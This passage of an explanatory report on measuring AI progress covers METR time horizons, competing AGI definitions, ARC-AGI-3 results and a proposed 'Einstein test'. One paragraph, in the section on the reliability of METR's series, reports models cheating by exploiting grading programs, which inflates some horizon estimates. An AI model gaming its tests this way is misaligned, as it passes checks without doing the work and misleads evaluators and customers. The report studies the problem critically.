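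The agents also have the unusual advantage of an exact specification. The standard for ZIP files specifies what a ZIP reader must do, whereas the engineer at the bookkeeping firm had no document stating that her customer wanted a total and the latest fifty invoices. SWE-AGI covers design, coding and testing far better than SWE-bench does, but it doesn't test whether agents can find out what people want. It also doesn't score speed or memory use, and Zhang and colleagues leave security and maintainability for later versions. Developers have released stronger models since February, so the scores are best read as a minimum for what AI can do now.

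### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A benchmark score of 80% doesn't show how big the problems are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method and collects the results, mostly for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

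METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as a two-hour task, because the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates from experts or from people who checked the task.

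Next, the AI attempts each task six times. Its success rate usually falls as tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. One can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *P*(*t*) is the AI's predicted chance of success, and *b* sets how steeply that chance falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting *P*(*t*) to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*b*), which is always shorter than *h* and often much shorter.

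Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The brackets give METR's 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

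Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled while the 80% horizon rose by less than half. The ranges overlap so much that this may be chance, and METR finds that the two horizons follow very similar trends over the whole series. But the gap between them matters for replacing an engineer. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours and 80% horizon of 70 minutes imply that *b* is about 0.6. Extending the same curve to a 99% success rate gives tasks of about 20 seconds. That figure is too unreliable to treat as a measurement. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and a few faulty tasks could change the result. But the figure gives an idea of how far a 12-hour horizon is from 12 hours of work that nobody needs to check.

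The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work alone. An AI that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks were in which group could already hand over the first third with some confidence.

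### How far the series can be trusted

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It estimates that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days using the previous set of tasks. The new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the values for some older models and raising GPT-5's by 55%. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had also affected the values.

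In May 2026 METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80% horizon as four hours. METR warned at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. If a model succeeds at most of those, its success rate falls to 50% at a task length beyond nearly all the data, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already uncertain, with a range of about 5 to 61 hours.

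Cheating makes long horizons even harder to measure. A model may get a good score without doing the task, for example by exploiting the program that grades it. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and people review the results. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours when it counted cheated runs as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered neither estimate robust. Counting cheated runs as failures makes more sense for an employer, because a program that passes its tests without working is useless to a customer.

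The human timings are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, reworked the calculation without treating them as exact. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were all too high or all too low by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which makes sense because an error that affects every task equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The post notes that the slope could be wrong if better engineers were timed on the harder tasks, making those tasks look shorter than they are, but only METR has the data to check this.

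A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this analysis, part of the early growth in horizons required little improvement in AI systems, and the later doublings represent more improvement than the earlier ones.

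METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

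In one of the new tasks, models had to design evaluations of AI that METR's researchers might want to use, and the researchers found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task is ordinary software engineering, but designing a useful evaluation has much in common with the start of an engineer's job, because both require working out what is worth building for a particular group of people, and no automatic test can check whether the choice was good.

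### Success rates inside AI companies

Records from OpenAI and Google show how agents perform on tasks that employees give them. Using these records, Naam found that AI reached an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the AI's tools. From the models' general capability scores, he estimates that METR's method would give horizons 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

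Part of the gap comes from timing different people. METR times people who have never seen the project, much like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on a program for years can often do the same task much faster, up to ten times faster by an estimate Naam cites. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 or 41 to about three or four. That is still large, but a trend that doubles every four months would close it in roughly six to eight months.

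The messiness of real work probably explains some of the rest. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR reports that AI did worse on the messier ones. It later found that AI agents' results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Open-source maintainers judge changes in a similar way, and a good maintainer will send back code that passes every test but is hard to read or duplicates an existing function.

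Employees' choice of tasks also affects the company figures. They may lower the success rate by giving an agent tasks they expect it to fail, since trying takes little effort, or raise it by keeping difficult work for themselves. A random sample of the firm's tasks would remove this problem. The figures also come mainly from work on AI research, and a bookkeeping firm's requests might be easier or harder.

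Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projected from METR's chart. Five months is a short period for judging a trend, but OpenAI's figures come closer than any benchmark to measuring how AI handles ordinary requests. Anyone who bases a forecast on METR's horizons has to explain why they are so much longer than OpenAI's.

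### More code and more finished software

Anthropic reported in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its programs in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is more meaningful than a count of all the code a model produces, because merged code has passed whatever checks the company applies. But Anthropic sells Claude and did the counting itself. The percentage also leaves out the human work around the code and doesn't show whether the company needed all that code. If AI writes longer programs than a person would have, its share rises without any extra benefit to users.

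For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside organisation METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but the company then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the 11-week investigation found human researchers still in control, with AI serving largely as their assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

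Employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. The estimate comes from informal polls and interviews. Like other measures of speed-up, it may count work that nobody would have bothered to do before. Employees also have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. A controlled trial would avoid the need for such guesses by randomly assigning comparable tasks to people with and without AI, then measuring the time until a reviewer accepts the result.

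The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied whether extra coding led to extra software. According to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly. If both figures applied to a group of developers who used to make 100 changes for every ten releases, they would now make 280 changes for 13 releases, or about 22 changes per release instead of ten.

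Delays in the human parts of the job would explain this well. If AI speeds up coding while people still settle requirements, review changes and decide when to release, unfinished work piles up waiting for them. But each release may also contain more improvements than before, or developers may be splitting the same work into smaller changes. Downloads also depend on how many people want a program, which more coding can't guarantee. The study measures how people and AI perform together, so it can't show what AI would achieve if it also did the reviewing and releasing.

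### Which thresholds AI has reached

AI writes most of the code at Anthropic, by the company's own count. This is the weakest of the four thresholds, and the evidence that it has been met comes mainly from a developer of the technology. The same may well be true at other AI companies, but it is less certain at software firms in general, where engineers may have older models, stricter rules or more awkward code.

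Whether AI completes specified tasks depends heavily on how good the specification is. By February 2026, the best model in SWE-AGI had built 19 of 22 programs when given an official standard, a fixed set of functions and automatic tests. AI has reached the threshold for work of that kind. For the requests that employees at OpenAI and Google actually make, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take minutes. None of these studies used a random sample of a firm's requests, so they can't show that AI has reached the threshold in general.

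None of these measurements shows AI doing the whole job under human direction. The benchmarks stop when the tests pass, and in the company records people are still involved, but nobody has separated their contribution from the AI's. Nobody in these studies ran a product for a year with AI as the only engineer. METR's evaluation-design task gives a little evidence about the early part of the job, deciding what is worth building, and the models did badly on it.

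The Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its coding AI, also hasn't been measured directly. METR's assessment doesn't settle whether it has been reached, because Anthropic's human researchers could remain in control even after AI had replaced every programmer. A company could learn more from a three-month trial in which one team worked without human coders and another worked without AI, on similar projects and with the same computing budget.

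## What matching the full range of human cognition requires

Hassabis gave the fullest version of his definition in January 2026, when the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed him on stage in Davos. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, reproduces the answer from YouTube's transcript. For Hassabis, "all the cognitive capabilities" of humans include producing a new theory in physics on the scale of Einstein's general relativity. They also include creating a new genre of art, as he credits Picasso and Mozart with doing, and a pastiche of known work would not count. The system has to be able to "potentially do that across all these domains". He then added physical intelligence and mentioned the elite athletes who were in Davos that week.

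Hassabis does not always include physical skill in his definition. The one he gave in Delhi a month later mentioned creativity and long-term planning but left it out, according to Sharma's *Current AI systems lack consistency, continual learning, says DeepMind CEO*. Whether physical skill is required could change a forecast by years. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told another Davos audience that AI can write code and pass the bar exam while nobody has a domestic robot, as Kahn reports. In October 2026 Hassabis still required the full range of human cognitive abilities, although he expected AGI sooner than he had before, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

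He sets the standard so high because the human brain is the only known proof that general intelligence is possible, and therefore the only working example to compare a machine with. Some human brains have produced new physics. In a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled the chess match between Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov. Kasparov impressed him more than the machine did, because the same brain that played chess on equal terms with a supercomputer could also speak five languages, drive a car and take part in politics.

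The argument is good evidence that the standard is attainable, but a weaker reason to adopt it, because people can accept the premise and still set a much lower standard. The researchers who define AGI by a well-educated adult, for instance, also start from humans as the only example of general intelligence. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), who work at Hassabis's company, think some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to artificial systems.

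### Breadth, consistency and height

The word "all" combines three demands. Breadth means that no human ability is missing. Consistency means that the system does not make foolish mistakes on things it can otherwise do. Height means that it matches the best people in each field. A system or person can meet some of these demands without the others. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, reaches a great height but can do nothing else. A capable office worker has breadth and a fair amount of consistency but lacks the height to found a style of painting.

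Since nobody can test every ability, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, suggested a practical rule for breadth on the Dwarkesh Podcast. People should keep looking for cognitive tasks on which the machine does worse than humans, and if they can't find one "with some effort", they should treat it as an AGI. This makes the claim testable, though much depends on who looks and for how long. A year of searching by people who would win money for finding a gap would be much better evidence than a week of searching by the developer's staff.

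On consistency, Hassabis complains that models win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, but still get elementary maths wrong when the question is worded in a certain way. He told the Delhi audience that human experts don't usually fail at easier versions of the problems they work on. People call this jagged intelligence. They also use the phrase for a system that is strong in one field and weak in another, but that is a lack of breadth rather than a failure to use an ability the system already has.

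It makes more sense to allow a system as many foolish mistakes as an expert makes on the same problems than to allow none, which would exclude every human. Experts misread questions, and Burnell and colleagues point out that quirks in a task's format can raise or lower people's scores as well as AI's. Hassabis sometimes asks for more. He said on a podcast quoted by Analytics India Magazine that a general intelligence should be "performing across the board at the PhD level". No person meets that standard, since someone with a doctorate in chemistry, for example, is usually an amateur in medieval history.

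### One person or many

Requiring an AI to match the best human performance creates the same problem on a larger scale. The AI would have to equal Einstein in physics and Mozart in composition, though neither man achieved anything comparable in the other's field. It would be competing with many people at once, each in their strongest field.

The more abilities a standard covers, the fewer individual humans meet it. Suppose there are ten abilities, and a person's level in each is independent of their level in the others. The chance of being above the median in all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The chance of being in the top 1% in all ten is (1/100)¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. In reality, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the true chances are much higher. Even so, most people are below average at something,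 and a person near the top in everything would be extremely rare.

Someone could fairly object that Hassabis is describing superintelligence and calling it AGI. One common definition of superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every field, so the objection depends on which humans the AI is compared with. A system that only equals Einstein in physics and Mozart in music does not qualify if the comparison is with the best human in each field, but it would be so far ahead of any one person in nearly everything that it would seem pedantic not to call it superintelligent.

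Legg avoids part of the problem by using more than one term. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes his scale. "Minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people can do. "Full AGI" covers the entire human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that. Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean something close to Legg's full AGI. The two DeepMind co-founders could therefore agree on everything a system can do but disagree about whether it is AGI.

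The best reply to the objection is that one kind of brain produced all these people. Einstein's and Mozart's brains had the same basic design, and the two men differed because of some inherited variation, their upbringing and many years of practice. A general design should be able to develop either man's abilities. This is a good reason to require that one AI design be able to reach each person's level after suitable training, but not that a single trained system reach all of them, since no brain has done so. Hassabis's wording fits either requirement, because "potentially" suggests the easier one and "across all these domains" the harder one.

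The reply also leaves open how reliably an AI must succeed. Out of those 10¹¹ people, a handful have formed a theory comparable to general relativity. An AI that did so once in a billion long attempts would strictly speaking match the human record, but it would be useless to a physicist.

### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set the bar lower and measured two models against it. They define AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. They don't require a "superhuman aggregate" of what all educated people know and can do, so an AI needn't match Einstein and Mozart. They also leave out physical skill, because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, co-wrote the paper, but in 2026 he wrote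 that he shares Hassabis's definition. The two definitions can't both set the threshold, since an AI could equal a well-educated adult without founding a genre of art.

The researchers took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which draws on more than a century of studies in which people took many different mental tests. Psychologists looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well, and treated each group as a sign of one underlying ability. Many of the main intelligence tests now follow this scheme. However, the method finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it may miss an ability that all healthy adults have to about the same degree, and an AI might lack that ability.

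Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the total, so that a system cannot score well by excelling at only one. Each ability's ten points are split among narrower skills. In reasoning, for example, a system can earn four points for working out hidden rules, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and adapting to feedback.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
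|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning on the spot | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
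| Storing long-term memories | Name a person met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List uses of a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy text quickly, react to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, but that rate is a poor basis for predicting when it will reach 100%. Ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because it could not process images or sound. Another 17 came from mathematics, reasoning, and reading and writing, which can add only three more because GPT-5 already has full marks in two of them. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

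Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing all ten scores, because a model could total 90% while scoring zero on storing memories. They also warn of "capability contortions", where a strength hides a weakness. For example, a model with a huge context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) can hold a whole program or a month of messages and appear to remember them. But this takes a lot of computation, and they argue that it fails on work that builds up over days or weeks.

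The scores are also less exact than they look. The researchers describe tasks, give examples, and leave people to judge whether a system can do them, so two graders may reach different totals. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every area tested, and by the arithmetic above, few well-educated adults would reach it.

Some of the lost points are hard to assign to one ability. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) discusses GPT-5's weaknesses one by one. Khoja also co-wrote the original paper. They report that models did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of completing patterns of shapes. When the same shapes were described in words, the best models gained between 15 and 40 points and beat most people. The models could apparently find the rule but had trouble seeing the shapes. On a set of spatial problems, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, up from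 43.8% for a model released 15 months earlier, while the human average was 88.9%. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary engineering to close gaps of this kind.

These results come from 2025, and newer models have probably closed some of the gaps. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not added any later models to the scores on their website. Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, when it runs inside software that lets it work as an agent, but nobody has published a score to check this against.

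### Profiles in place of a total

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, published Google DeepMind's own proposal for measuring progress. It also has ten parts, which they call cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

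Evaluators would first give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the system can't have seen them in training, and an independent body should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The evaluators would then calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. A score of 70 for attention would mean that it did better than 70% of the sample. Percentiles put faculties such as attention and memory on the same scale, which avoids a common problem with averaging scores.

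The sample would consist of adults with at least a secondary education, chosen to represent the population. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that beats the median in all ten faculties to do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile in every faculty could match almost anyone in the sample. They add that more scrutiny would still be necessary, because no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 99th percentile is roughly the level of the tenth-best person, and the sample would almost certainly include no one of Einstein's ability. A percentile test can therefore provide good evidence of breadth but almost none of the exceptional ability that Hassabis demands.

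Nobody can yet use the framework to rank current models, since the profiles Burnell and colleagues present are of hypothetical systems. They found few good tests of learning, metacognition, attention or social cognition, and many of the good tests that exist are public, so models may have trained on them. Google therefore opened a public contest to create new tests, which Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI*. Burnell and colleagues do not treat creativity as a separate faculty because people disagree about what makes a new work good, especially when the work is unlike anything before it.

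### Learning an unfamiliar game

A demanding test of learning already exists. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games made by ARC Prize, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks and competitions. The player gets no instructions, so it has to explore each game to find out what its actions do, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach that goal. The games use only very basic knowledge that people bring to any puzzle, and ARC Prize keeps some of them hidden so that developers can't train on them.

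About 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, played the games first, and people could solve every game. For each level, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the players who finished it. The benchmark compares an AI's action count with this median because finishing a level doesn't show how quickly a player learned. A program that tries every possible move may eventually finish, but only after far more experience than a person needs.

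Models did very badly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. The models often understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then did far better, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports. Its best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the software around the model, and 99.9% with another. The difference comes from how each harness handles what the model has worked out so far. With the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra has to write notes and decide which ones to carry forward. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own model to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it grows long.

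The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 96.7% in the OpenAI-style harness with reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. So a good part of what looked like weak reasoning probably came from Astra losing its earlier reasoning and having to rebuild it from notes.

Either number can be defended as the real one. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparing companies and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. But the human players did not have to forget their reasoning after every move and reconstruct it from a notebook. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any tools built into it, and by that rule the 99.9% counts. They admit that this makes the same model seem more intelligent when someone improves the software around it.

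In the OpenAI-style harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way. Hassabis's list of gaps in January 2026 included learning from only a few examples, according to Kahn, but that gap has closed, at least in these games.

ARC Prize still does not call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it warned when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove this ability. In the benchmark's small, closed games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each level has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it. A new employee faces rules that change, colleagues who disagree about the goal, and actions whose results take months to appear.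 Astra's score shows that AI can learn a small, fixed world very quickly, which few people would have predicted from the scores below 1%, but it is not direct evidence of whether AI can learn a job.

### The abilities Hassabis says are missing

Hassabis most often names four gaps: continual learning, long-term memory, long-term planning and consistency. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), Kantrowitz asked him whether larger versions of existing systems would be enough to fill these gaps. Hassabis leaned towards thinking that one or two big new ideas would be needed, but he had no doubt that large models of the present kind would be a key component of the final system.

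Continual learning means that a system keeps learning after its developers release it. Today a company trains a model and then stops changing it, so it is "kind of frozen and put out into the world", as Hassabis said in Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026). The model can use what it reads during a conversation, but it starts the next one unchanged. In an interview on CMSWire, Hassabis called learning "almost a defining feature" of AGI, because by "general" he means able to learn in any field.

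He told Kantrowitz in January that nobody had solved the problem, and the results since then don't show that anyone has. Astra learns each game from its notes or its preserved reasoning, and neither changes the model. If it played a hundred games, it would retain nothing for the next one unless someone gave it the notes. Khoja and Hiscott judged continual learning the most uncertain of all the gaps and the only one that needs a breakthrough. They meant a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering, and they thought a complete change of approach was probably unnecessary.

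A system can have either long-term memory or continual learning without the other, although Hendrycks and colleagues score the two together. A model that can look up a customer's name in a file of old conversations has a kind of memory, but it would not get better at handling angry customers the way a person does after a few hundred of them. Hassabis wants systems to store only what matters, as he says the brain does, whereas a context window holds everything, useful or not. The gap between Astra's two scores suggests that better ways of keeping and condensing information can bring large gains without any change to the model. That is encouraging for memory within one task, but none of these tests lasted for months, so they can't show whether the same methods would work over a year.

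Models also struggle with retrieval, the other half of memory, because they confidently state false things. Khoja and Hiscott reported that GPT-5 did this on more than 30% of questions in a test of obscure facts without internet access. Anthropic's models did it far less often, but still more often than people. A search engine can hide this weakness for public facts, but it can't help a system recall what a colleague told it months ago.

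Hassabis says that current systems can plan over short periods but not over the long ones that people manage. The published tests of planning measure something very different from this long-term ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point out of 100, and their example is a 14-day trip to three cities with a limited choice of flights. GPT-5 gets the point. The puzzle has a correct answer that can be found in one sitting, and nothing goes wrong halfway through, whereas planning a career or a five-year research programme mostly consists of changing the plan as things go wrong.

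The best evidence on longer work comes from software. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Tasks that long would be hard to do without some planning. But METR's tasks come with a clear goal, and 16 hours is a small fraction of a year. Hassabis's complaint from February may well be out of date for projects of a day or two, but there is little evidence either way for projects of several months.

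The evidence of improvement is weakest for consistency, because hardly anyone measures it directly. A benchmark normally reports how many problems a system solved, so a score of 90% doesn't show whether the failures were the hardest problems or the easiest. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes solved and sometimes failed the same task, on about a third of tasks of similar length, which shows that inconsistency was a real problem in 2025. Khoja and Hiscott describe another example, in which models' scores fell sharply after an engineer enlarged some visual puzzles without changing their logic, a change that a person would hardly have noticed.

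A direct test would not be difficult to run. Evaluators could take problems that a system has solved, write an easier version and several rewordings of each, and count how often the system fails the new problems. They would give the same set to human experts who had solved the originals. Hendrycks and colleagues already recommend rewording questions to catch models that have memorised the answers, so much of the work would also serve that purpose. If the system failed the easier versions no more often than the experts did, Hassabis's complaint that systems win Olympiad medals but make mistakes in school maths would no longer apply, at least in the subjects tested.

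## Testing for theory formation and creative genius

Most tests give an AI a question whose answer somebody already knows. Such tests can't show whether the AI could produce something like general relativity, because much of Einstein's achievement was deciding what question to ask. Hassabis's definition of AGI requires achievements of that kind, so anyone who adopts it needs a way to test for them.

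### Solving, conjecturing and theorising

Hassabis ranks new conjectures and theories above solutions to existing problems. In the Davos interview that Marcus transcribed, Hassabis was unimpressed by how many Erdős problems AI had solved. These are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open.

Astronomy has clear examples of each kind of achievement. Edmond Halley solved a stated problem when he used Newton's laws to work out when a comet would return. The theory already existed, and anyone could see whether the comet came back. Kepler made a conjecture, an unestablished claim well worth checking, when he proposed that planets move in ellipses. Newton formed a theory. His ideas of force and mass explained the ellipses and let people ask questions that would have made little sense before, such as how much matter the Sun contains.

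In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) similarly divide discoveries in physics into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new frameworks. They find AI discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third. They acknowledge that the boundaries blur. For example, Karl Schwarzschild's work was technically just a solution to Einstein's equations, but it led physicists to black holes.

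Programs such as Graffiti, for the study of networks, and the Ramanujan Machine, for number theory, generate conjectures automatically. Shalyt and colleagues say that new ideas are easy to produce when there are enough possibilities to search, and that the difficult part is judging which ones are worth pursuing. One could test whether an AI can do this by giving mathematicians a mixture of human and AI conjectures without saying which is which, then counting how many of each they choose to work on and how many turn out to be useful. The second count might take ten years.

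### What Einstein had to change

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, uses general relativity to examine what a discovery of this size requires. In 1911, Newton's law of gravity still predicted almost every motion in the solar system. The known exception was Mercury, whose orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's law predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Astronomers had suspected that an unseen planet, which they called Vulcan, was pulling on Mercury. They had good reason to, because the same kind of reasoning about Uranus had led them to Neptune in 1846.

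Einstein was more concerned about a conflict between theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, but in special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, no influence travels faster than light. He also had a well-known clue, that all bodies fall at the same rate. They do so because a body's inertia matches its response to gravity, which experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion. In 1907 Einstein realised that acceleration mimics gravity. A person in free fall feels no weight, and a person in an accelerating box feels pulled towards the floor.

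To build a theory on this idea, he had to stop treating gravity as a force that acts within a fixed space. In general relativity, matter curves space and time, and falling bodies follow the curvature. Einstein didn't know the mathematics he needed, so in 1912 he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. By 1913 they had nearly found the right equations, but they rejected them because they wrongly concluded that the equations didn't reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. It took Einstein two more years to return to this approach and reach the final version:

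R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the matter and energy present. Einstein presented these equations in November 1915, a week after showing that his theory accounted for Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had observed that orbit long before, so the more impressive evidence came in 1919, when Arthur Eddington and others measured starlight passing near the Sun during an eclipse. The theory predicted that the light would bend by about 1.7 arcseconds, roughly twice what Einstein had calculated in 1911, and the measurements favoured the larger figure.

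Zahavy uses this history to argue that language models cannot make such discoveries. He distinguishes induction (finding a rule that fits the data), deduction (working out what follows from given premises) and abduction (inventing an explanation). Newton's law fitted the data so well that a system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct. Deduction couldn't supply Einstein's premises either, because it starts from premises. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions. As The Decoder explains, he also accepts that models can choose among known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease. He thinks they can't invent a cause that nobody has described.

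Zahavy argues convincingly that fitting data would not have been enough. But he also calls language models "structurally incapable" of inventing the premises, and the history of physics can't establish that. He concedes that an AI might notice the contradiction between two theories. It could then propose many possible premises, work out the consequences of each and discard the failures. We would have to find out by experiment whether it would ever propose the right one.

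### The Einstein test as a procedure

Hassabis proposed such an experiment in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. He has also described a version with a 1901 cut-off, in which the AI would have to produce Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity. He hasn't published a detailed protocol, but a full test would need at least five steps:

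1. **Choose the cut-off.** A system with texts up to 1911 could read Einstein's 1907 idea about acceleration and gravity, and his first calculation of how gravity bends light. A cut-off before 1907 would make the test much harder. The 1901 version has a different problem, because Einstein's 1905 paper on light relied partly on measurements published in 1902.
2. **Assemble the texts.** The system should have what a well-read physicist of the time had, including tables of observations, advanced mathematics, and work in German and French.
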